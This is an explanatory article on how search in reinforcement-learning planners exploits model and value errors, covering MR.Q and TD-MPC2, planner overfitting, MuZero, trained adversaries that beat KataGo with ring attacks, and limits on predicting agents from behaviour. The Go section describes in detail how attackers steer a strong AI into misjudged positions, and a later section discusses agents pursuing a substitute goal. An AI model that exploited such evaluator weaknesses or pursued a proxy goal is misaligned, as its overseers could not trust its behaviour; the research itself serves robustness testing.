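Chang and colleagues tested the older explanation directly, using two agents with similar networks and training. TD-MPC2 is a leading planner for simulated robots. MR.Q also learns a model, but only to improve its internal representation of the situation. It acts from a learned policy without searching. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2.

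The search plans three steps ahead. In each round it rates 512 action sequences, 24 of them from the learned policy and the rest random. It then draws the next round's random sequences around the 64 best. After six rounds it has rated about 3,000 sequences for one decision, and most of the later ones resemble sequences that scored well earlier. If a high score came from an error, the search concentrates on sequences that share that error.

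| | MR.Q | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where search raised the score | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Error in plan ratings, humanoid standing task | 4.0 | 41.2 |
| Change in score from search, same task | −757 | +234 |

Search lowered MR.Q's score on the standing task by most of the 1,000 possible points, even though MR.Q's ratings were about ten times as accurate as TD-MPC2's. Across all 17 tasks, the two agents' models were comparably accurate, so model accuracy can't explain why search helped TD-MPC2 and harmed MR.Q.

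Chang and colleagues trace the harm to how the value function learns. Both agents use an update of the form

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

The agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. The update then estimates the value of continuing with the learned policy's action in *s′*. Without search, the agent goes on to take such actions, and their results correct the value function. Because an agent with search usually takes a different action, its value function keeps relying on estimates for the policy's actions but seldom gets data about them. Overestimates spread to earlier states through later updates, and the search uses the inflated values to choose its plans.

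Training the value function on the search's own choices would remove the mismatch, but each training step would then need 256 separate searches.

To measure the overestimation, Chang and colleagues reset the simulator to recorded states, ran the trained agent from each one 100 times, and compared the average result with the value function's estimate. Adding search to MR.Q produced overestimation on nearly every task. It also hurt performance on every task except one with a four-legged "ant", where search helped and the overestimation was lowest. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its estimates were still much too high on the five tasks where its learned policy did better without search.

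That pattern is only a correlation. The repair provides better evidence because it changes the overestimation without changing the search procedure. The repaired agent, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate, both in training and when rating plans. The estimates tend to be similar for actions with plenty of data and to differ elsewhere, so taking the minimum mostly lowers the ratings of unfamiliar plans.

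In the warehouse example, if the robot rates each of the 100 worthless plans by the lowest of ten independent estimates, the chance that any of them is rated above the familiar plan falls from near certainty to about one in a million. The robot would also miss more good plans, rejecting an unfamiliar plan worth 2 about 82 per cent of the time. The benefit is smaller if the ten estimates share errors, which they may because the networks learn from the same data.

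Chang and colleagues tested MRS.Q on more than 50 tasks from three benchmarks, with the same settings throughout. The table gives average scores. The first row uses a different scale from the others.

| Benchmark | MR.Q | MR.Q with search | TD-MPC2 | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (5 tasks) | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control (28 tasks) | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid robot without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
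| Humanoid robot with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The repair recovered nearly all the performance that MR.Q had lost when search was added. Whether search then helps depends on the task. Search helped greatly with the humanoid robot with hands, where MRS.Q also did far better than TD-MPC2. On the DeepMind Control tasks, MR.Q still did slightly better without search. Chang and colleagues found that the minimum matters less on these tasks, perhaps because the tasks give frequent rewards and never end early.

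Reducing the repair's ten value functions to two lowered the score by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands. Twenty did about as well as ten. Rating plans by the average of the ten, while keeping the minimum in training, lowered the score by 0.33 on Gym, so the repair is needed when the planner chooses a plan as well as during training. Adding the minimum to TD-MPC2 raised its average score on all four benchmarks, although the gain on Gym could be chance.

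The experiments show that search can do serious damage even at a horizon where the model is good. Model accuracy still matters, because compounding error can explain why longer horizons fail. All the agents looked only three steps ahead, partly to keep that error small, and all the tasks were simulated control problems.

### Planner overfitting

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "planner overfitting" for behaviour that exploits errors in the agent's model. The agent is like a student who memorises a faulty answer key, and whose practice scores rise with more study while exam results get worse.

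In one experiment, a simulated spacecraft had to land gently in a target area. Researchers trained a model on 40,000 recorded episodes, then trained policy networks of different sizes entirely inside the model. Larger networks could represent more complicated policies. The score inside the model kept rising as the network grew from 1 hidden unit to 2,000, but the score in the actual environment rose until about 250 units and then fell, because the extra complexity was fitting the model's mistakes.

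They also proved a bound that applies to any restriction on the policies a planner may choose from. The planner loses at most the gap in reward between the best policy overall and the best permitted one, plus twice the model's largest error in valuing any permitted policy. Permitting more policies reduces the gap but can only increase the largest error, so a narrower choice may do better when the model is poor.

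Shortening the horizon is one such restriction, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, had shown. They shortened it by lowering the discount factor that the planner uses, γ, below the true one, γ\*. If the model rests on *n* samples of every action in every state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^*-\gamma}{(1-\gamma^*)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

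where *R*max is the largest possible reward, |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be best under some model of the environment. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness and disappears when γ equals γ\*. The second is the cost of the model's errors, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

With 10 states and two actions, there are 1,024 possible policies. A planner that maximizes only the next reward has one candidate, barring ties, because the model's predictions of later states can't affect its choice. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, at least 256 policies could be optimal depending on the model, so there are many more ways for model errors to lead the planner to the wrong policy.

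Jiang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. With between 5 and 50 short records of experience, the best planning discount averaged well below 0.99, and it rose with more data. The formula is too conservative for choosing a horizon. Arumugam and colleagues calculated that on problems like these, following it with fewer than 50,000 samples would mean ignoring the future entirely. Jiang and colleagues had more success with cross-validation, in which they made a plan using part of the data and tested it on a model built from the rest.

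The same thing happened with UCT, even when the rules were exact. On a problem that took hundreds of steps, a moderate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the budget rose from 5,000 to 100,000 simulations. A small search tree is itself a rough sample of the future, and searching too deep overfits that sample.

Arumugam and colleagues found a third restriction that works, in which the planner assumes that it will sometimes act at random. This lowers the value it assigns to any plan that depends on precise predictions. With four actions and a random choice one time in ten, a plan that needs ten exact steps in a row would succeed only 46 per cent of the time. A wide, safe route loses much less value. As with the horizon, the best amount of randomness fell as the model improved.

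### How MuZero's prior hides its model's errors

MuZero's learned model should be less reliable for actions the program seldom takes. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how much less reliable it is. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then gave each model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the actual total.

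For the agent's own behaviour, predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate. The error grew with every further step, even within the 5 or 10 steps over which the model had trained. He and colleagues also tried every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) from many states. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern held in all three tasks and seemed to become clearer with more training.

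When He and colleagues used an early version of the same model to evaluate the better policy that its agent followed later in training, the estimates were badly wrong in the pole and spacecraft tasks. More search can't fix this, since the search would reject the better policy even after finding it.

To see how this affects planning, they replaced the value function with random rollouts through the model. In some tests they also replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for every action, so the policy no longer guided the search. This unguided search worked to some extent in the pole task, though much less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in the other two tasks.

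With the prior restored, searching with the learned model beat the prior alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but the gain was small compared with the gain from searching with the true rules. In Breakout, it didn't beat the prior. In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that the prior kept the search near the agent's usual actions and that the model's errors were smaller along those paths. So besides saving time, the prior keeps the search away from plans that the model would evaluate incorrectly.

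MuZero's performance collapsed when its search ignored the policy prior, and Hamrick and colleagues blamed the value function. Jinke He and colleagues removed the value function, but search without the prior still failed in two of three tasks. The value function and the learned model both seem to be unreliable when the search considers behavior unusual for the agent.

MuZero's model can look good on familiar tasks despite its faults, because the prior favours actions that the model understands. The faults may appear only when the prior has less influence on the search, as with a much larger search budget. A new situation can also expose them if the prior no longer favours those actions. He et al. tested three tasks, none involving chance, and warn that their results may not apply to later programs that train the model differently.

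### Signs that search is selecting errors

An observer can run these checks on an agent before relying on it in a new building.

1. *Compare predicted reward with actual reward.* Record the rating of each plan the agent chooses and the discounted reward that follows. Bad luck will average out over many decisions, but selected errors won't. It also helps to carry out some randomly picked plans in a simulator. If their ratings are right on average and those of the chosen plans are too high, the search is selecting errors.

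2. *Raise the search budget and see whether performance falls.* A fall means that the extra search is finding plans that only look better, as MuZero's did in unfamiliar mazes. A steady score does not prove that the ratings are sound. In the warehouse example, going from 100 unfamiliar plans to 10,000 leaves the reward at 0, and only the robot's expectations rise.

3. *Look for disagreement within an ensemble.* Train several models or value functions on the same data from different random starting points, and compare their ratings of the chosen plan. If they agree about the usual route and differ widely about pushing the pallets, the high rating for pushing is probably a guess. This check can give a warning before the robot moves. It will miss any error that the networks share. Chang and colleagues used their ensemble to lower ratings and did not test how well disagreement predicts failure.

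The results depend on the situations in which the observer runs the checks. An agent can pass all three checks in ordinary use and still fail against an opponent who steers it into positions it misjudges.

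## Testing for hidden weaknesses: the experiments with Go programs

Go programs are useful for testing how a planner handles an opponent who looks for its mistakes, because the planner has the exact rules and a clear goal. Any blunder must therefore come from the value function, the policy prior or a search that stopped too early.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, one after the other, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

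Most of the experiments used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plans much like AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo plays better than any human once it has more than about 128 simulations per move.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo and published their first results in 2022. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than itself, and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy prior. The attacker therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

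A new attacking program would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started by training it against early, weak versions. They moved on to a stronger version each time the attacker was winning often enough, and then gradually raised KataGo's search budget.

The first attacker used 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered in the areas that KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. After KataGo's last move before passing, its network predicted a win by about 134 points on average, but KataGo lost by about 86 because it passed.

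Lan, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) that players would normally capture the stranded stones before counting, which would make KataGo the winner. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on, with its optional features for human-style play switched off. The weakness was easy to remove. The attacker could no longer win when KataGo had 32 simulations, and the attacker lost every game once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early.

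They then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the passing rule in place, and the attacker found a more serious weakness. It builds a small group that looks dead and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game, the attacker started the small group at move 20 and began closing in at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning such a game above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

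The table shows how often this attacker won, with the number of games in brackets.

| KataGo's simulations per move | With the passing rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% (1,048) | 100% (1,000) |
| 4,096 | 95.7% (1,052) | 97.3% (1,000) |
| 1 million | not tested | 82% (50) |
| 10 million | not tested | 72% (50) |

With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo takes more than an hour to choose each move on a high-end home computer. The attacker used 600 simulations per move and was trained with under 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6 per cent of that compute, won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

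The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it had roughly a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

People can also use the strategy without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

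### Why more search does not remove the fault

The researchers tested whether the ring itself causes the misjudgement. They compared pairs of positions in which swapping one or two stones broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo's network rated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the network learned to judge a group's safety by local patterns, and that this method fails on these large, looping groups, which are normally very rare.

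Search can't easily correct this, because the same network evaluates nearly every position in the tree. It rates the ring as safe in every branch until one of them reaches the capture.

In a made-up example, the opponent needs four exact moves to capture the ring and has five plausible moves each time. The value function rates KataGo's chances at 0.99 in every position before the capture, so the search does not favor the opponent's correct moves. Only about one line in 625 reaches the capture. This lowers the average rating for ignoring the threat from 0.99 to about 0.988, which is still higher than the 0.97 rating of a safe move. If the opponent needs eight exact moves, only one line in about 390,000 reaches the capture.

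More search helps because it finds some captures early enough to avoid them. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. They then gave KataGo more simulations at those positions.

| Simulations | Positions where KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
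| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These games came from an older attacker that had trained against at most 256 simulations. The final attacker, which trained against up to 131,072, learned to set longer traps. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million simulations, the capture came 8.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in the older attacker's wins. When the researchers gave KataGo 1 billion simulations on five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

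The fall in the attacker's win rate at larger budgets also overstates how much search improves KataGo's judgement. The attacker predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did no searching, and these predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. The attacker lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at 1 million simulations, but in five of the nine it had reached a position where correct play would have won. When the researchers let it simulate KataGo's search, it found the winning move in all five, though one case took 100,000 simulated visits for each of KataGo's replies.

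### Weaknesses in other programs and other positions

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method against its own copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that, in a later version of that study, the attacker won 90 per cent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 simulations. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 simulations plays at a level between that of a top-300 professional and slightly above the best humans.

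This attacker also exploited the scoring at the end of the game. It did not pass until the board was nearly full, and then AlphaZero passed and lost. Timbers and colleagues found that the policy prior gave passing such a low probability that the search did not consider it until very late. The value function then predicted a certain win. In one case, further simulations lowered the estimate to 0.23, but AlphaZero still passed because passing already had the most visits. The researchers' best guess is that boards on which passing would lose had appeared only at the start of AlphaZero's training.

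Lan and colleagues searched directly for positions that Go programs misplay, without training an opponent. They took recorded games and added one or two stones that changed neither who was winning nor the best move. They checked this using KataGo with 800 simulations, giving it the best move from the original position as a hint. The table shows the share of 19 games in which they found at least one position where the added stones made KataGo choose a losing move.

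| KataGo's simulations | One added stone | Two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

Across the main experiments, each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, and one bad position was enough to count as a success, so these percentages don't show how often KataGo blunders. The largest budget was also only 50 simulations, below the level at which KataGo outplays the best humans.

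The mistakes were often obvious, however. Amateur players confirmed all the sampled blunders that the network made without search and 70 per cent of those it made with search.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. The network's input also includes the recent moves, which now make it look as though KataGo has just played a pointless stone. This seems to matter, because Lan and colleagues found that the network relied heavily on the latest move, and that averaging its output over two different move orders cut the success rate of adding one stone from 84 to 58 per cent. They also had no way to steer a real game into the positions they found, whereas the trained attackers do this.

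### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network running only 32 simulations. But after about 50 per cent more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of its games against the same network running 4,096 simulations.

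In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Simulations | Best attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

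One attacker found a weakness in the December 2023 network that didn't involve a ring. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and then needed to recapture one. A rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal, so a group of the attacker's that had been dead survived. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves this rule forbids, yet the attacker won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations. It did much worse when KataGo used more.

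For the second defence, the researchers trained a KataGo network against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the updated network, and repeated this nine times. The final network lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the network, won 81 per cent of its games when the network searched with 512 simulations. It won only 4 per cent when the network used 4,096, so the defence had made search more effective against this attacker.

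To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are about as easy to defend against, though they differ in size, position and the shape of the small group inside. The network apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning a rule that covers them all.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's weakness came from its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but an attacker using rings still beat it. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the new program at 512 simulations.

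Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, the training method these programs share. A program that meets only opponents with its own strengths and blind spots may never have to learn how to judge a ring. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, or updating the program while someone is attacking it. They also suggest finding attacks with methods that use less compute, since training the attackers in the nine rounds took 18 times as much compute as training the defence.

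No published defence of a Go program seems to have held up against newly trained attackers. The ring attack still worked in May 2024, after 17 months of training against it. It is unclear whether the attack works on KataGo's newer networks.

### How well playing strength predicts behaviour

An observer who knew KataGo's record would have confidently predicted that it would beat an opponent who plays like a beginner. The earlier argument about Deep Blue, that an observer can predict the winner without predicting the moves, works only if the program correctly judges the positions that arise. KataGo was far stronger than any human, but that did not ensure it would judge them correctly. An observer who knew about the ring could have made a better prediction, as Pelrine did when he relied on KataGo to ignore the threat.

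A stronger Go program does not necessarily have a more reliable value function. Lan and colleagues compared four programs and found that Leela Zero's value function was the hardest to fool, although KataGo beats Leela Zero in more than 99 per cent of games. Policy priors were harder to fool in stronger programs, and KataGo's was the hardest.

A weaker program can be safer by accident. Partway through training, the attacker that later learned to use rings began to lose to a very early KataGo network while beating much stronger ones. The early network didn't seem any better at detecting the traps. It played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to protect it.

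On the other hand, a dedicated opponent had to search hard for these weaknesses, and KataGo's record was a good guide to how well it would play in ordinary games. The attacker that uses rings played about a million training games. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the fault before.

Timbers and colleagues point out that if a program is judged only by its result against the worst possible opponent, a strong chess program that loses to one clever sequence of moves scores no better than one that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

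But how rare these failures are depends on who is playing. Once the ring strategy was public, other people used it to beat several leading programs. Some failures occur even against an unskilled opponent. A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that chose legal moves at random. Searching with only four simulations per move made the network much harder to beat.

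Nobody in a warehouse is trying to make the robot fail, so its record predicts its performance better than KataGo's did against the attacker. Still, a new building can make rare situations common, and the robot's search tends to choose plans whose value it overestimates. Its designers could adapt the method from the Go experiments by training a program to arrange pallets and orders in a simulator so that the robot fails.

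If that program finds nothing, the robot may still have a serious weakness. When Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess version of AlphaZero, their method beat an early version but none of the later ones. They think it failed against the later versions because the attacker never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from.

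## Predicting a planner from its past behaviour alone

The attackers that beat KataGo could run its network on any position they chose. An observer often has much less access to an agent, perhaps only a record of the situations it met, what it did and what happened next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how much an observer can infer from such a record about the agent's choices in a new environment. This depends mainly on how often the agent has already met the conditions that the new environment imposes.

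### What the observer assumes

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's picture of the world as a structural causal model. This consists of variables, a fixed function that determines each variable's value from other variables and hidden factors, and a probability for every combination of hidden factors. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual function, and leaves the other functions unchanged. For example, a doctor could intervene on patients' blood pressure by giving them a drug that forces it to a certain level. This is different from selecting patients who already have that level, because they may differ from the others in ways that also affect their health.

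The observer does not know the agent's causal model, but assumes that the agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility under it. Utility is a score between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see. The observer also assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it. The record of the agent's behaviour must be long enough to show those effects exactly.

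A grounded agent has correct beliefs about every action open to it. This is a stronger condition than AIXI's convergence theorem provides, because the theorem covers only the actions AIXI takes. An observer can check the agent's beliefs about an action only if the agent has sometimes tried it. The results therefore concern familiar actions in an unfamiliar environment, and do not cover a warehouse robot that has never pushed a stack of pallets.

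An agent is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would not be best under any model that fits the record. The agent is strongly predictable if only one decision remains. When there are only two possible decisions, the definitions are equivalent.

### Two treatments and five kinds of patient

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1, and tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. Each patient has a blood pressure of 0 or 1 and belongs to one of five equally common types. The type, which nobody can see, determines the patient's blood pressure and response to each treatment.

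The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which forces blood pressure to 1. The table shows the past results and two models of what the second drug would do. A 1 in the treatment columns means the patient ends up healthy.

| Type | Past blood pressure | Past, treatment 0 | Past, treatment 1 | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
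|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Healthy | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the past data perfectly. They make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. Their predictions differ for types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen those patients with a blood pressure of 1. A system with model A will choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and a system with model B will choose treatment 0.

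The observer can still put limits on the system's preference, which is the share of patients it expects treatment 1 to make healthy minus the share it expects for treatment 0. Types 1 and 4 contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The other three types make up 60 per cent of patients, and the system may believe that they all respond only to treatment 1 or all respond only to treatment 0. The preference therefore lies between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since this range includes both positive and negative numbers, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

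An observer who looked only at past patients with a blood pressure of 1 would probably have predicted that the system would choose treatment 1, which worked for all of them, whereas treatment 0 worked for half. That prediction is right if the system believes that blood pressure is unrelated to the hidden differences between patients. The past data do not show whether it does.

### When the record rules out a decision

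Suppose instead that 80 per cent of past patients already had a blood pressure of 1. Of all patients, 60 per cent had that blood pressure and recovered with treatment 1, and 20 per cent had it and recovered with treatment 0. The known difference is now 0.4 and only 20 per cent of patients are uncertain, so the preference lies between 0.2 and 0.6. This range is entirely positive, so the system will choose treatment 1 whatever it believes about the remaining patients. The table shows two more cases, and its middle columns again give shares of all patients.

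| Blood pressure already 1 | Of these, healthy with treatment 1 | Of these, healthy with treatment 0 | Preference for treatment 1 | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | −0.4 to 0.8 | Neither |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 0.2 to 0.6 | Treatment 0 |
| 80% | 40% | 30% | −0.1 to 0.3 | Neither |
| 95% | 50% | 40% | 0.05 to 0.15 | Treatment 0 |

Theorem 1 gives the general test. The change gives some variables new values, and the agent may also see other facts about a case before it decides. For each decision, let *m* be the share of cases in the old environment that match both the new values and those facts when the agent takes that decision. Let *u* be the average utility in the matching cases, and *b* the share of cases that lack the new values. The observer can rule out a decision *d*\* if and only if some other decision *d* satisfies

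$$\frac{m_d\,u_d}{m_d+b_d}>\frac{m_{d^*}\,u_{d^*}+b_{d^*}}{m_{d^*}+b_{d^*}}$$

The left fraction is the lowest value that a grounded agent could give to *d* after the change, and the right fraction is the highest it could give to *d*\*. If the agent sees nothing else before deciding, both denominators equal 1 and the test reduces to the sum in the medical example. Whenever the test fails for every *d*, Bellot and colleagues can build two models that fit the same record, one of which makes *d*\* the better choice, so no other analysis of the record could do better under these assumptions.

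In the medical example, the known difference cannot exceed the share of patients who already had a blood pressure of 1. If that share is half or less, the observer cannot rule out either treatment, even if treatment 1 has cured every such patient and treatment 0 has cured none. A record is therefore least useful for predicting what an agent will do in conditions it has rarely met.

Extra information about a patient can make the system's choice harder to predict. Suppose that 90 per cent of past patients had a blood pressure of 1, and that a tenth of those also had a rash. For patients with both, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 never did. The observer wants to predict what the system will do for a patient on the second drug who has a rash. The system may believe that the drug will give a rash to patients who did not have one before, and the record does not show how they would respond.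 The value of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.09/0.19, or 0.47, and the value of treatment 0 as high as 0.10/0.19, or 0.53, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0.

### Other kinds of change

An observer who has watched the agent in several environments can predict its behaviour better. Suppose a new hospital gives every patient both the second drug and a special diet. In the old hospital, only 30 per cent of patients had a blood pressure of 1 and ate that diet, too few to rule anything out. But if the agent has also worked on a ward where everyone ate the diet and 80 per cent had a blood pressure of 1, the observer can use the record from that ward. Theorem 2 extends the test to such cases by using the best limits from any of the environments.

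Theorem 3 covers the opposite case, where the agent learns that something will change but not how. The observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. This happens, for example, when a hospital tells the system only that "blood pressure works differently here".

Data from the new environment help with prediction, even if they do not show how well any treatment works there. In another version of the medical example, the system moves to a population of older patients, 90 per cent of whom have a blood pressure of 1 for unknown reasons. Both the system and the observer know this percentage. By Theorem 4, the system's preference for treatment 1 in patients with that blood pressure lies between about −0.56 and 1. Theorem 4 gives only a sufficient condition, so an agent that does not meet it may still be predictable.

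### Imperfect models, searches and goals

Real agents are not perfectly grounded, and they may pursue a slightly different goal from the one the observer sees. The table shows how the range of the preference for treatment 1 changes when the observer allows for both. The last column shows the made-up case in which 80 per cent of patients already had a blood pressure of 1 and the original test ruled out treatment 0.

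| What the observer assumes | Original case | 80% case |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grounding and the observed goal | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.8 |
| The agent counts at least 90% of healthy patients as healthy | −0.64 to 0.82 | −0.46 to 0.82 |
| It also counts at most 10% of unhealthy patients as healthy | −0.46 to 0.82 | 0.08 to 0.64 |

An error of 0.1 is just enough to stop the observer from ruling out treatment 0 in the second case. (Bellot and colleagues report a slightly narrower range for the original case, −0.55 to 0.88, because they estimated it by sampling possible beliefs.)

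The third row is their example of an agent that has learned a substitute for its intended goal. They assume only that the agent usually counts a healthy patient as healthy. The agent may also count every unhealthy patient as healthy, so the observer can never rule out a treatment on this assumption alone. The fourth row adds a limit on how often the agent counts unhealthy patients as healthy, and the observer can again rule out treatment 0 in the 80 per cent case. An observer therefore needs to know both how the agent's learned goal could reject outcomes that meet the intended goal and how it could accept outcomes that don't.

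Knowledge of the causal structure narrows the range. For example, if the system's causal model has no hidden link between blood pressure and health within each age group, the system can infer more about patients on the drug from past patients of each age.

Bellot and colleagues allow a margin of error, λ, for a planner with a limited search budget. The planner may miss a better decision if it is better by λ or less, so the observer rules out a decision only when another beats it by more than λ under every model that fits. In the 80 per cent case, treatment 1 is better by at least 0.2, so the prediction still holds if λ is below 0.2.

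λ is hard to find. Comparing two treatments takes almost no search, but choosing among forty-step routes takes a lot. In the earlier chain of states, random search almost always missed the ten-step path and so earned none of the reward. The margin there would have to be as large as the reward, so the observer could not rule anything out.

The negative results still hold when the planner's search budget is limited. An observer who does not know how well the planner searches must consider more possible planners, so they cannot rule out a decision that a perfect planner might take. Knowing that the budget is very small can help, because the planner will then mostly follow its policy prior, but that is information about the planner's design and is not in the observer's record of past behaviour.

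The paper also warns that its bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important, because its causal models allow no loops. This matters for a robot that replans at every step as the warehouse responds to its actions.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer cannot infer some of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even in the environment where the observer watched it. Under the definition of fairness that Bellot and colleagues use, an agent considers a decision fair to a person if it expects the same utility had the person belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so if a decision gives members of one group an average utility of 0.7, the agent may believe that the same people would have had any average from 0 to 1 in the other group. The believed average minus the actual one therefore lies anywhere from −0.7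 to 0.3. By Theorem 5, this range is always 1 wide and always includes 0, so behaviour can never show that the agent believes it is being unfair, or that it believes it is close to fair.

Harm is somewhat easier to bound. Here, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off under a default decision. In the original medical data, treatment 0 makes 40 per cent of patients healthy and treatment 1 makes 60 per cent healthy. If treatment 0 is the default, the system may believe that treatment 1 also works for everyone treatment 0 would have helped, and so harms nobody. Or it may believe that treatment 1 fails for all of them, and so harms 40 per cent of patients. If treatment 1 had made 95 per cent healthy, the system could believe that it harmed at most 5 per cent.

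In symbols, with *E*₀ and *E*₁ as the two success rates, the share harmed lies between max(0, *E*₀ − *E*₁) and min(*E*₀, 1 − *E*₁). (Theorem 6 as printed has *E*₁ where the paper's own definition of harm requires 1 − *E*₁. The two versions happen to give the same range for the original data.)

These beliefs affect behaviour if designers forbid the agent from making any decision it considers harmful. The observer may then be unable to tell which treatments the agent will refuse. More search does not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the agent's model.

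### What adapting to many changes reveals

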